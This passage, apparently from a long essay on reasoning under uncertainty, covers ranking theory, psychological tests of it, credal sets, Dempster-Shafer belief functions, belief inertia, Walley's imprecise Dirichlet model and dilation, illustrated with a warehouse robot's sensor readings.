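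That is a reasonable attitude to human belief, but it is less helpful to an engineer who has to decide how many ranks a sensor reading is worth. The robot's sensor has measured error rates, and the figure of one rank per reading came from their likelihood ratio of 10. It could not have been derived from ranking theory alone.

### Infinite ranks and decisions

Regularity is easier to satisfy with ranks than with probabilities, because a ranking function can give every exact position in an aisle a rank of 0. Huber points out that a ranking function can always give every real possibility a finite rank, however many there are.

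An infinite rank, though, is as permanent as a probability of 0, and Spohn's conditionalization requires infinite ranks to stay infinite. Plain conditionalization also creates new ones, because it gives infinite rank to whatever contradicts the evidence. Conditional ranks don't provide a useful fallback belief when the condition has infinite rank. One convention then gives every proposition a conditional rank of infinity, and another gives rank 0 to everything except a contradiction, so a pallet and a spill get the same rank under either convention.

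Using ranks to make decisions is harder than using them to store beliefs. We can't calculate an expected loss by multiplying losses by ranks. In 2000, Phan Giang and Prakash Shenoy proposed an alternative that measures the value of outcomes in ranks too.

The robot's best outcome is to drive through safely, its worst is a collision, and a detour falls in between. Its designers first decide what risk of collision would be exactly as bad as a detour. Suppose they choose the risk of driving when "blocked" has rank 2. The robot then drives if the rank of "blocked" is above 2, is indifferent if it is 2, and takes the detour if it is lower. It would therefore drive before any readings, be indifferent after one, and take the detour after two. If collisions were worse, the designers would choose a higher rank.

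When both options are risky, the method can disagree with expected utility. In Spohn's example, an academic with a secure job is offered a more exciting one that may not become permanent, and the present employer responds by offering a chance of promotion. Under Giang and Shenoy's method, the academic should accept the new job if their confidence that it will become permanent exceeds the lower of the promotion's value and their confidence of getting it. If the promotion's value is 2 and their confidence of getting it is 3, becoming more confident of the promotion makes no difference to the decision.

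Spohn finds this advice plausible here, but admits it may look quite implausible in other cases. In 2017, he knew of no extensive applications of ranks to complex decisions and saw no clear way to use them in game theory, whereas textbooks on standard decision theory contain worked methods for both.

### Do people's beliefs follow the ranking laws?

Ranking theory describes ideal agents, but Hanbin Go and Britt Anderson, psychologists at the University of Waterloo, have tested it on students. Their 2024 paper, *Behavioural And Theoretical Support for Ranking Theory as an Alternative Model*, reports five experiments. Their October 2026 paper, *What I Disbelieve*, reports six. Five of these appear to use the same data as the earlier ones, since the numbers of participants are almost exactly the same.

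In the first two experiments, 168 students online and 63 in a laboratory rated how much various things would surprise them, from 0 for "not surprising" to infinity for "impossible". One question was about meeting a lifelong Quebec resident who spoke only one language. The median online rating was 0 for French, 1 for English, 5 for Spanish and 10 for Urdu. The laboratory group gave similar answers, so people can evidently use such a scale.

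But the students often broke the minimum law. The median for "Spanish or Urdu" was 8, when it should have been no higher than the 5 for "Spanish". For September temperatures in Boston, the medians did fit the law, with 6 for −9 to 0°C, 2 for 1 to 10°C and 2 for either. Go and Anderson conclude that people tend to average the two ranks. This also counts against probability as a description of human belief, since "Spanish or Urdu" can't be less probable than "Spanish".

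A third experiment, with 200 students, also asked about negations. Most students obeyed the law of negation, except when they imagined holding 900 of a lottery's 1,000 tickets. Many then said both winning and losing would surprise them to some degree.

The 2026 paper reports that the lottery was the only exception, but its results from another experiment suggest otherwise. In that experiment, 290 students considered an urn with 30 red balls and 60 black and yellow balls in unknown proportions. They rated their surprise at drawing "red", "black", "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". These form two pairs of opposites, so if everyone had obeyed the law of negation, at least half of the ratings would have been 0, but the median rating was 3.

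The urn comes from a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black explains both preferences, because the first suggests that it is below 1/3 and the second that it is above 1/3. In the experiment, about 49% of the students showed this pattern in their first pair of bets and 31% over four rounds, but only 8.6% showed it in their ratings. In the one new experiment, 209 students gave ratings but placed no bets, and 6.4% showed the pattern.

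Go and Anderson suggest that the pattern comes more from betting than from belief. That may be right, but the ratings could also be too coarse to capture what influences people's bets. In the new experiment, 41% of the students showed no difference in surprise between the propositions. Among the students who also placed bets, the ratings barely correlated with the bets (0.07).

In the remaining experiment, 201 students played hide-and-seek against computer opponents that chose among three rooms with fixed probabilities. After 140 turns against each opponent, the students gave both ranks and probabilities for the rooms. In the seeking condition, when an opponent used all three rooms equally often, 58% of the students gave matching ranks and 34% gave matching probabilities. Go and Anderson conclude that ranks were closer to the true probabilities. But three equal ranks are easier to give than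 three probabilities close to 1/3, and equal ranks appear to have counted as a match whatever their size. Across all the opponents, the students' probabilities correlated at 0.87 with the true ones, compared with 0.77 for their two-sided ranks.

The experiments also tested whether ranks behave like logarithms of probabilities. The 2024 paper reported a logarithmic relationship in the first two experiments. The 2026 analysis found good support for such a relationship only in the hide-and-seek game, where it explained 55% of the variation in ranks. In two of the three questionnaire experiments, the logarithmic formula predicted the ranks less well than their average did.

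## How can an agent represent ignorance?

Neither suspended judgment in ranks nor a probability of 0.5 shows whether an agent has balanced evidence or no evidence at all.

Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* (2018) illustrates the problem with three urns of 100 marbles each. The agent knows that the first has 50 black and 50 white marbles. It knows that the second has only black and white marbles, but not how many of each. It knows nothing about the colours in the third.

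The probability of drawing a black marble at random from the first urn is 0.5. The principle of indifference also gives 0.5 for the second urn. For the third, the principle gives 0.5 if the agent divides the possibilities into "black" and "not black", but 1/11 if the agent divides them by the eleven basic colour terms in English.

The philosopher James Joyce argues that finding the right division wouldn't solve the problem. The agent has good evidence for 0.5 only for the first urn. If it adopts any precise number for the other two, it acts as if it had evidence it lacks.

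### Flat on which scale?

Continuous quantities cause a similar problem. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, discusses a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 metres. If an agent treats all lengths equally, the probability that the next cube has sides of at most 1 metre is 1/2. But a cube with sides of at most 1 metre is the same as a cube with faces of at most 1 square metre, and if the agent treats all areas up to 4 square metres equally, the probability is 1/4.

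Probabilities and log-odds conflict in the same way. Suppose the robot arrives in a new warehouse, where an unknown proportion of the aisles are clear, and can check each aisle reliably. Its prior over this proportion could be flat in probability, so that a proportion between 0.1 and 0.2 is as likely as one between 0.5 and 0.6. Or it could be flat in log-odds, which is known as Haldane's prior. This prior gives the same weight to each of the infinitely many 10 dB ranges, so the range from 0 to 10 dB (proportions of 0.5 to 0.91) gets as much weight as the range from 10 to 20 dB (0.91 to 0.99).

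Both priors belong to a family for which Bradley gives a simple formula. If the robot starts with no preference between "clear" and "blocked", and then finds s clear aisles among the first n, its credence that the next one is clear is:

(λ/2 + s) / (λ + n)

The robot behaves as if it had already seen λ aisles, half of them clear, so a larger λ makes it learn more slowly.

| λ | Credence before any aisle | After one clear aisle | After 15 clear aisles out of 20 |
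|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.502 | 0.523 |
| 2 (flat in probability) | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.727 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.750 |
| 0 (flat in log-odds) | undefined | 1 | 0.750 |

After finding one aisle clear, a robot whose prior is flat in probability has a credence of 2/3 that the next aisle is clear. With Haldane's prior, the formula for this credence gives 1, so a prior that seems to represent ignorance produces certainty after a single observation.

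Haldane's prior isn't a true probability distribution, because its weights add up to infinity, so the calculation behind the formula doesn't strictly hold here. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) shows that a single observation doesn't fix this. But a small positive λ gives a true distribution with almost the same effect. With a λ of 0.02, the robot is supposed to know nothing, yet before it has seen any aisles it is 99% confident that the first two will be in the same state.

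As λ shrinks towards 0, these distributions approach one that gives a probability of 1/2 to all the aisles being clear and 1/2 to all of them being blocked, according to *Approximation of improper priors* (2013). A robot that started with exactly this distribution would be certain after one clear aisle that all the others were clear too, and a blocked aisle would then leave it with no defined belief. If λ is above 0, however small, a robot that has seen one clear aisle and one blocked one again gives the next aisle a probability of 0.5 of being clear.

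Jaynes defends Haldane's prior in *Prior Probabilities* (1968). He imagines a large population with conflicting opinions about how likely an experiment is to succeed. Everyone then receives the same piece of evidence, which multiplies their odds by the same factor. Jaynes considers the population completely ignorant if the distribution of opinions is the same as before. The evidence shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount, and only a flat distribution over log-odds, which is Haldane's prior, stays the same under every such shift.

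Jaynes gives the example of a chemist who finds a jar of an unlabelled compound and sees one sample dissolve in water. The chemist would reasonably infer that the rest will dissolve too, but the prior that is flat in probability gives the next sample only a 2/3 chance of dissolving. However, this example doesn't start from complete ignorance, because chemists already know that samples of the same compound tend to behave alike. Jaynes also points out that Haldane's prior becomes flat in probability after one success and one failure. He concludes that a prior flat in probability suits someone who knows that both results are possible.

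### A distribution over chances

The table also shows the difference in resilience that defenders of precise probabilities point to. The robots with λ = 2 and λ = 200 both start at 0.5, but the same 20 aisles move the first robot's probability much further. A second-order distribution, which spreads an agent's credence over the possible chances, can therefore record how firmly the agent holds its 0.5.

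Such a distribution can also distinguish kinds of ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* describes three tennis matches imagined by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin. In the first, the agent knows that the players are evenly matched. In the second, it has never heard of either player. In the third, it knows that one player is much better, but not which. In each match, the agent might give the first server a 0.5 probability of winning. But its distribution over that player's chance of winning could have a sharp peak at 0.5 for the even match, be spread out for the unknown players, and have most of its weight near 0 and 1 for the uneven match. Haldane's prior is an extreme version of this last shape.

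If an agent maximises expected utility and its average credence in black is 0.5 for both urns, it will value a single bet on either equally. The spread of its credence matters only if it can learn something before it chooses. Many people, however, would rather bet on the urn with known contents. An agent could give extra weight to well-supported probabilities, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this would depart from the standard theory as much as credal sets do.

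The agent must also choose a distribution over chances, which brings back the problem of scale. And it is not always clear what the chances are. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Few people could say what distribution they should have over the "chance" that the next object is toothpaste.

Others think that a probability needn't convey how much the agent knows. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that 50% means only that two outcomes are equally likely. It compares this to the way people answer "no" when asked whether vaccines cause autism or whether drinking monkey blood does, though dozens of studies address the first question and none address the second. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind an answer can ask about that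 separately.

This is a good defence of using probabilities in conversation, but it doesn't help a robot that has stored only the number. The essay also claims that someone with no knowledge should say 50%. In one of its examples, somebody divides the outcomes of an unknown process into two groups and arbitrarily calls one "heads" and the other "tails". The arbitrary labels are a reason to treat the groups alike. There is no such reason with the third urn, and black, white and red can't each have a probability of 50%.

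### Sets of probabilities

With a credal set, the agent doesn't have to choose one probability function. The lower probability of a proposition is the smallest value that any function in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. (If the set comes arbitrarily close to a value without reaching it, that value counts as the limit.) The two are linked:

upper probability of A = 1 − lower probability of not-A

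For the first urn, every function in the set gives black a probability of 0.5. For the second, the set can contain functions that give black every probability from 0 to 1, which makes the set vacuous about black. The set for the third urn can be vacuous in the same way, so it no longer matters whether the agent divides the possibilities into two colours or eleven.

Bradley explains how sets of probability functions can distinguish evidence of symmetry from a lack of evidence. For the first urn, every function in the set gives black and white the same probability. For the second, a function may give black a higher probability, but another function in the set then gives white that same higher probability. Bradley also cites a proof that if a set must stay the same however we relabel the possibilities, it has to contain every probability function. Using this set avoids the contradiction about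 the cubes, but an agent that starts with it can't learn by conditioning.

The difference between the upper and lower probabilities measures how imprecise the agent's opinion is. It is 0 for the first urn and 1 for the second. But it doesn't reliably measure how much evidence the agent has. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, the agent might keep a wide range of probabilities despite having plenty of evidence. The range can also be narrow when the agent knows little. Vallinder describes a collection of coins in which every coin biased towards heads has a counterpart equally biased towards tails. If someone picks a coin at random, it could have any bias, but the probability of heads on the first toss is exactly 0.5.

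A credal set also contains more information than a list of probability ranges. In Ellsberg's urn, 60 of the 90 balls are black or yellow, so each of these colours has a probability between 0 and 2/3. Every function in the set also makes the two probabilities add up to 2/3, a constraint that the separate ranges leave out.

Sets are also useful when an agent knows the probabilities of single events but not how they are related. Suppose the robot knows that two aisles each have a 0.9 probability of being clear, but not whether a toppled shelf would block both. The probability that both are clear is then between 0.8 and 0.9. If the robot assumed the aisles were independent, it would get 0.81, near the bottom of the range.

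### The case for imprecision

The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book popularised the term "imprecise probabilities", argued that when an agent has little information, no amount of reasoning can reveal a single correct probability. An agent that suspends judgment should then be able to decline both sides of a bet. An agent with a precise probability can't always do this, because if it expects to lose 10 cents by buying a ticket, it expects to gain 10 cents by selling it at the same price. It therefore finds at least one side of every bet acceptable.

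A standard argument for precise probabilities is that a bookmaker can make a sure profit from anyone whose betting prices break the laws of probability. This argument assumes that the agent must take one side of every bet. Suppose an agent will pay at most 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a marble is black, and at most 30 cents for a similar ticket on white. If it has to sell any ticket it won't buy at the offered price, a bookmaker can buy both from it at 35 cents each. The agent receives 70 cents and pays out $1.

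An agent that may refuse to trade can avoid this loss. In Walley's approach, the lower probability is the highest price at which the agent will buy a ticket, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which it will sell one. Bradley cites a theorem that an agent's buying prices are the lower probabilities of some credal set if and only if the prices never commit the agent to a sure loss and the agent accepts every combination of bets that guarantees a gain.

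Joyce argues from evidence instead of betting, and holds that an agent's set should include exactly the probability functions compatible with its evidence. This works well for the urns but is harder to apply to everyday beliefs. Vallinder considers how likely a friend who loves spicy food is to have an extremely hot curry for dinner. A probability of 0.001 seems too low and 0.9 too high, but the evidence doesn't set exact limits between them, so a range from 0.04 to 0.37 can be just as arbitrary as a single number.

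It is also unclear what state of mind a wide set represents. On one common view, the agent's belief is vague, and each function in the set is a way of making it precise. Elliott, in *How to Read a Representor* (2025), finds this plausible for a range from 0.339 to 0.341, because people with those credences would behave in much the same way. But a range from 0 to 1 includes both certainty that a proposition is true and certainty that it is false. People with those credences would behave very differently, and it is hard to imagine a state that resembles both. Elliott proposes interpreting a set by the role it plays in a theory of belief and choice. For a robot, this means looking at how its program updates the set and uses it to choose.

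### Belief functions

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed another representation that can leave part of an agent's belief uncommitted. In Dempster-Shafer theory, an agent can assign weight to a group of possibilities without dividing that weight among them. The weights sum to 1. The belief in a proposition is the total weight on groups in which every possibility makes the proposition true, and its plausibility is 1 minus the belief in its negation.

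Suppose a worker tells the robot that the aisle is blocked. There is an 80% chance that the worker looked at the right aisle, and otherwise the message is irrelevant. Based on this message alone, the robot puts a weight of 0.8 on "blocked" and 0.2 on "blocked or clear".

| | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 0.8 | 1 |
| Clear | 0 | 0.2 |

If the robot used a single probability of 0.8 for "blocked", it would have to give 0.2 to "clear", even though the message doesn't support "clear". With a belief function and no message, it would put all its weight on "blocked or clear", which gives each possibility a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1.

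Every belief function can be translated into a credal set whose lower probabilities match its beliefs, but some credal sets have no matching belief function. The theory also has its own rule for combining independent sources. The robot multiplies their weights, discards combinations of contradictory claims, and scales up the remaining weights. If a second, equally reliable worker also reports that the aisle is blocked, the robot's belief in "blocked" rises to 0.96.

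If the second worker instead reports that the aisle is clear, the robot assigns a belief of 0.44 to each possibility and leaves 0.11 uncommitted, down from 0.2 after the first message. The conflicting reports therefore bring the robot closer to a precise 0.5, whereas an agent using credal sets might widen its range when witnesses disagree.

### Suspended judgment in ranks

Ranking functions also avoid the problem of choosing how to divide the possibilities. For the third urn, the agent can give every colour a rank of 0. The rank of "not black" is the lowest rank among the other colours, so it is 0 whether there is one other colour or ten. The same works for the cubes, since every length and every area can have rank 0.

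But an agent that suspends judgment about black has the same ranks for all three urns, and would have the same ranks if it knew that the probability of black was between 0.4 and 0.6. A credal set can represent all these differences. However, an agent can easily learn from rank 0, since a single "blocked" reading ends the robot's suspended judgment.

### Choosing with a set

Suppose an agent learns that between 30 and 70 of the marbles in the second urn are black. A ticket pays $1 if the next marble drawn is black. The agent can buy or sell one for 40 cents, or do neither.

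| Option | Expected gain if the probability of black is 0.3 | Expected gain if it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | −10 cents | +30 cents |
| Sell | +10 cents | −30 cents |
| Do neither | 0 | 0 |

Under maximin expected utility, the agent chooses the option whose worst expected gain is highest, so it does neither. Under maximality, it rules out an option only if another is better under every function in the set. No option here is better than another under every function, so the agent may choose any of the three. At a price of 25 cents, the agent buys under both rules. An agent with a precise probability of 0.5 would buy at any price below 50 cents.

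The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, E-admissibility, which allows only options that are best under at least one function in the set. Suppose the agent can buy at 39 cents, sell at 41, or do nothing. Whatever the probability of black, at least one of the trades has an expected gain of 1 cent or more, so Levi's rule forbids doing nothing. Maximality allows it, because neither trade is better than doing nothing under every function.

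Hill explains that maximin ranks all options but violates the sure-thing principle, while maximality respects the principle but leaves some options unranked. The principle requires a preference between two options to depend only on the cases where their outcomes differ.

### Caution and indecision

If the agent knows nothing about the mix in the second urn, its set includes a function that gives black a probability of 0. Under maximin, it would therefore prefer to bet on black from another urn that it knows has only one black ball in 100. This seems far too cautious.

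Hill replies that an agent's set of probabilities needn't include every one that its information leaves open. With a range from 0.4 to 0.6, the agent would prefer the unknown urn, because the urn's worst case would be 0.4 instead of 0.01. But the agent's choices under maximin don't reveal whether it narrowed the range because of what it believes or because it is willing to tolerate uncertainty. This difference matters if, for example, climate scientists are supposed to supply the probabilities for a policy while the public decides how cautious to be.

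Maximality avoids this extreme caution, but it often leaves the agent without a recommendation. The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that this leads to paralysis. Defenders of credal sets reply that having no preference is sometimes reasonable, and that it differs from indifference. Adding 1 cent to the prize for one of two bets settles the choice for an agent that is indifferent between them, but it may make no difference to an agent that can't compare them.

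This reply justifies the agent's state of mind, but a robot in an aisle still has to act, and even standing still is an action. Its designers can use maximality to rule out bad options and a second rule to choose among the rest, such as maximin or a default like taking the detour.

A series of choices can cause more trouble. Elga describes two bets, offered one after the other, on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. An agent that takes both is sure to gain $5. But if its set of probabilities is vacuous about heads, each bet has an expected value anywhere from −$10 to $15. An agent that considers each bet separately must then refuse both under maximin, and may refuse both under maximality.

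Elga concluded that rational agents should have precise probabilities, because no decision rule for sets of probabilities could rule out refusing both bets. He later acknowledged that some rules can. For example, an agent that knows both offers are coming can compare whole plans, and taking both bets beats refusing both under every probability function in its set. But the agent has to stick to its plan, because if it refuses the first bet anyway, the second is again a gamble it may refuse. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argue that a reasonable rule may permit refusing both bets, as long as it doesn't require it. Maximality meets this standard, but maximin, applied to one bet at a time, does not.

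## Can an agent that starts from ignorance learn?

An agent with a credal set learns by conditioning every probability function in the set. Suppose the warehouse robot knows nothing about an aisle, so its set includes every credence in "clear" strictly between 0 and 1. In log-odds, this range has no lower or upper limit. A "blocked" reading lowers every value by 10 dB, but subtracting 10 from every real number leaves the same set of numbers. After a million readings, the robot's set still includes every credence between 0 and 1, a problem philosophers call belief inertia.

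A range with ends does move. Suppose the robot's designers instead start it with every credence in "clear" from 0.9 to 0.999.

| "Blocked" readings | Lowest credence in "clear" | Highest credence in "clear" | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0.474 | 0.990 | 0.516 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.909 | 0.826 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.49975 | 0.491 |
| 4 | 0.0009 | 0.091 | 0.090 |
| 6 | 0.000009 | 0.000998 | 0.001 |

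The first two readings make the robot's opinion much less precise, and by the sixth it is precise again. In log-odds, however, the range stays 20.5 dB wide, and each reading moves it down by 10 dB. The range of credences looks wide in the middle of the table because credences change fastest around even odds. After three readings, every function in the set favours "blocked", though the one at the upper end only barely does. If the upper end had started at 60 dB, this would have taken seven readings.

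### A set of priors that can all learn

The robot's sensor has known error rates. A coin of unknown bias is harder, because the agent also has to decide how much each toss should affect its prediction of the next one. Beta priors are a common choice for this. An agent with a Beta prior behaves as if it had already seen *a* heads and *b* tails, where *a* and *b* can be any positive numbers, including fractions. If the coin then lands heads *n* times in a row, its credence that the next toss will land heads is:

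(a + n) / (a + b + n)

Any agent with a single Beta prior will eventually learn the coin's bias, so a set of all Beta priors sounds like a reasonable way to start from ignorance. But the set as a whole learns nothing about the next toss. Choose any credence x strictly between 0 and 1, any positive *a*, and let

b = (a + n)(1 − x) / x

This *b* is positive, so the prior is in the set, and putting *b* into the first formula gives exactly x. The credences in heads therefore still cover everything between 0 and 1, whatever *n* is. After 1,000 heads in a row, for example, the prior with *a* = 1 and *b* = 99,099 gives heads a credence of 0.01.

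That prior initially made tails almost certain, but Vallinder proves that excluding such extreme priors, an option Joyce mentioned without endorsing, does not solve the problem. Suppose the set consists of the Beta priors whose initial credence in heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. One of them has *a* = 4,500 and *b* = 5,500, so its credence in heads starts at 0.45 and rises only to 0.5 after 1,000 heads in a row. In general, after any series of tosses, the set's range of credences still includes the whole initial range. This happens because the set contains stubborn priors, which give the initial credence as much weight as a huge number of earlier tosses would. With enough tosses, each prior's credence gets close to the coin's true chance, but after any given number of tosses, the credence of some prior in the set has hardly changed.

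Even this set doesn't represent complete ignorance. Bradley points out that all its members assign a credence of at most 1/2 to getting one head and one tail in the next two tosses. A vacuous set has no such limit, and it includes priors on which each head makes tails more probable. Bradley thinks inertia is the correct result for a vacuous set, since an agent that can't rule out such priors has no idea what the tosses are evidence for. Joyce accepts inertia for the coin on similar grounds.

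### Ignorance about everything

Vallinder argues that an agent's inability to learn about one strange coin extends to nearly everything if its credal set must contain all the probability functions compatible with its evidence, and no others.

Under this requirement, an agent with no evidence must start with every credence function that is compatible with having no evidence. The agent should still have a credence of 0.3 in rain *given that* the chance of rain is 0.3, and a credence of 1/2 in heads *given that* the coin and the toss are suitably symmetrical. But these constraints on conditional credences don't determine how likely it is that the chance is 0.3 or that the coin and the toss are symmetrical, so they allow any credence in rain or heads. Regularity excludes only 0 and 1. The agent therefore starts with a vacuous credence in every proposition that could be either true or false.

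Learning a chance would get the agent out of this state. People usually estimate chances from observed frequencies, but this agent can't, as the coin example illustrates. Inspecting the coin for symmetry isn't enough, because the agent would also have to know that the coin's size and the time of day make no difference, and that knowledge comes from physical theories about which it is equally ignorant. Asking an expert doesn't help either, because the agent has a vacuous credence that the person is one. Vallinder concludes that the agent's credence in a proposition remains vacuous unless its evidence logically entails the proposition or its negation. The agent can still make a few comparisons, such as that four heads in a row are more likely than five.

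An agent with precise credences might also choose a very stubborn prior. Vallinder replies that this agent is at worst permitted to choose one, while an agent that must include every compatible function is required to include the stubborn ones. Even with a stubborn prior, the precise agent will eventually reach the truth.

This is a convincing argument against letting evidence alone determine a credal set. It doesn't count against credal sets chosen in some other way, as Vallinder acknowledges.

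### The imprecise Dirichlet model

In 1996, Walley proposed a set that starts out vacuous about the next observation but can still learn. For a coin, it contains all the Beta priors for which *a* + *b* equals a fixed number *s*. (Dirichlet priors extend Beta priors to more than two outcomes, which gives the model its name.) After *h* heads in *n* tosses, the range of credences in heads runs between these limits:

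lower limit = h / (n + s)

upper limit = (h + s) / (n + s)

Before any tosses, the range is 0 to 1. With *s* = 2, seven heads in ten tosses narrow it to between 7/12 and 9/12, or 0.583 and 0.75. Seventy heads in a hundred tosses narrow it to between 0.686 and 0.706.

The number *s* is how many imaginary tosses the agent adds to the real ones. Counting them all as tails gives the lower limit, and counting them all as heads gives the upper limit. The width of the range is s / (n + s), so it falls to one half after *s* tosses. Users of the model normally set *s* to 1 or 2, which makes the agent learn quickly. After a single head, the range is already 1/3 to 1 with *s* = 2, or 1/2 to 1 with *s* = 1. The evidence doesn't determine which value of *s* is right. The model also assumes that the order of the tosses carries no information, so the agent can't notice that a coin has started to behave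 differently.

Within these limits, the model solves the problem of how to divide up the possibilities. Suppose someone draws ten marbles from the third urn, putting each one back, and seven are black. With *s* = 2, the agent's range of credences in black is 7/12 to 9/12 whether it distinguishes two colours or eleven. An agent with a single flat prior would have a credence of 8/12 in black if it distinguished two colours and 8/21 if it distinguished eleven.

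Bickis, in *The Geometry of Imprecise Inference*, explains geometrically why this set can learn. Plot each Beta prior as a point, with *a* + *b* as its horizontal position and half of *a* − *b* as its vertical position. Priors that make the same prediction lie on the same line from the origin. Each toss moves every point one unit to the right, and half a unit up for heads or down for tails. Walley's priors form a vertical bar of height *s*, which keeps its height as it moves away from the origin and so crosses an ever narrower range of lines. The set of all Beta priors, by contrast, is a wedge that extends to the right without end, so it still crosses every line after any number of tosses.

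The same picture helps in finding suitable sets for other kinds of data. Fixing the strength of the prior isn't always enough. With normally distributed measurements, for example, the range for the predicted value would remain infinite. Bickis describes a set that works for the lifetimes of components that fail at a constant rate. After *d* failures in a total of *t* hours of use, the expected lifetime is between t / (d + 1) and (t + 1) / d hours. Three failures in 300 hours give a range of 75 to about 100 hours. Before the first failure, there is no upper limit. The added 1 in each formula is a built-in assumption, like *s*.

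### When observations can be wrong

Walley's model assumes that the agent sees every outcome correctly. *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani, 2005) drops that assumption. It proves that if every outcome has some chance, however small, of being mistaken for every other, the agent's probability range for the next outcome stays at 0 to 1 no matter how many observations it makes. The result also holds if the agent is unsure of the error rate and spreads its credence smoothly over all the possible rates.

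This is because Walley's set contains priors arbitrarily close to certainty that the coin always lands heads. If the agent never misreads a toss, a single tail refutes that hypothesis, so the evidence has infinite weight. If the agent misreads one toss in a hundred, a coin that always lands heads would still produce ten apparent tails in a row with probability 1 in 10^20. That is enough evidence to outweigh most of the priors, but some began with odds of more than 10^20 to 1 in favour of the hypothesis. The agent is then in the same position as the robot with an unlimited range of log-odds and a noisy sensor.

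Piatti and colleagues show that negative probabilities can result from trying to avoid this by applying Walley's model to what the agent sees and correcting for the error rate afterwards. With an error rate of 20% and no heads in ten recorded tosses, even the upper limit for the probability of heads is below zero.

Piatti and colleagues conclude that it is unclear how anyone can justify using the model in practice, since observers can never completely rule out mistakes. Their example suggests a less drastic conclusion. An observer records 12 outcomes of one type and 23 of another, with an error rate of 20%. When they plot the prediction for the first type against the prior's initial credence in it, the curve seems to reach no higher than about 0.34. Its climb to 1 is visible only when they magnify the last hundred-thousandth of the scale. Excluding this sliver and the matching one near 0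 would let the agent learn again, but its initial range would no longer be exactly 0 to 1, which they consider incompatible with prior ignorance. For a robot with an imperfect sensor, this loss matters little. With an initial range from 0.001 to 0.999, seven "blocked" readings would bring the top of the range down to 0.0001.

### Dilation

Learning can also make a precise credence imprecise. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) uses an example from the statistician Andrew Gelman. The world's greatest boxer is about to fight the greatest wrestler, and the agent has no idea who will win. Someone also tosses a fair coin. A witness to both events then reports whether they "match", meaning that the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or that it landed tails and the wrestler won.

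Suppose the coin and the fight are independent, and consider one function in the agent's set, which gives the boxer a probability π of winning. It gives "heads and the boxer wins" a probability of π/2, and "tails and the wrestler wins" a probability of (1 − π)/2. These add up to 1/2, so:

P(heads | match) = (π/2) / (1/2) = π

The set contains functions with every π from 0 to 1. If the agent learns that the events match, its credence in heads therefore goes from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. If it learns that they don't match, the probability of heads is 1 − π, which covers the same range. Statisticians call it dilation when every possible result of an observation widens the range for a proposition. The robot's first "blocked" reading also widened its range, but that wasn't dilation, because a "clear" reading would have narrowed it.

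It seems odd that an agent can know in advance that it will lose a well-founded credence whatever it hears, but the alternatives aren't obviously better. A match is equally likely whoever wins the fight, so the report of a match is no evidence about who won. But the agent now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. If it still has no idea who won, it can't be confident that the probability of heads is 1/2.

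Dilation is more troubling when the agent has to act. Before the report, a ticket that costs 40 cents and pays $1 on heads has an expected gain of 10 cents under every function in the set. After either report, the ticket's worst expected result is a loss of 40 cents, so an agent that chooses by the worst case will refuse it. An agent that foresees this would pay up to 10 cents to avoid hearing the witness. It could also decide beforehand to buy the ticket whatever the witness reports, and this plan has a higher expected value than refusing does under every function in the set. As with Elga's two bets, the agent then has to follow the plan even when it would refuse the ticket if it chose again using its new beliefs.

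### Changing the update rule

Dempster's rule, which can combine the reports of two workers in the warehouse, can also replace conditioning here. It keeps the credence in heads at 1/2, but moves the agent's belief about the boxer from the interval [0, 1] to exactly 1/2, whether the agent hears that the events match or that they don't. An agent that knew this would happen could have adopted 1/2 before hearing either, so its new precision doesn't come from the evidence.

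A puzzle about three prisoners shows a more serious problem. The authorities have picked one of three condemned prisoners at random for parole. Prisoner A asks a guard to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the guard truthfully does. If A is the one to be paroled, the guard can name either, and nobody knows how the guard would choose. Conditioning every function in the set changes A's chance of parole from 1/3 to a range from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule raises it to exactly 1/2 whichever name the guard gives. Suppose an agent uses Dempster's rule to price a ticket that pays $1 if A is paroled. A bookmaker could buy the ticket from the agent for 34 cents before the guard answers and sell it back for 49 cents afterwards.

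Gong and Meng prove that an agent that conditions every function can't suffer this kind of sure loss. Nor can it be certain in advance that what it learns will narrow its range for a proposition. But its ranges are always at least as wide as those from Dempster's rule, and if it starts in a vacuous state, it stays there however strong the data are.

*A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions* (Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated agents that bet on coins to test whether narrower ranges help an agent make better choices. In each game, an agent saw four tosses and could then bet on the fifth at a random price. It played 1,000 games in a row with the same coin and remembered every toss. The researchers repeated this series 1,000 times for each of five coins, whose chances of heads ranged from 0.1 to 0.9.

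Agents that used Dempster's rule did almost exactly as well as agents that conditioned a credal set, under every decision rule. Both did worse than an agent with a single flat prior. Agents that chose by the worst case earned the least, because they declined about 76 or 77 of every 1,000 bets. Among agents that used ranges of probabilities, those that gave more weight to the best case earned the most.

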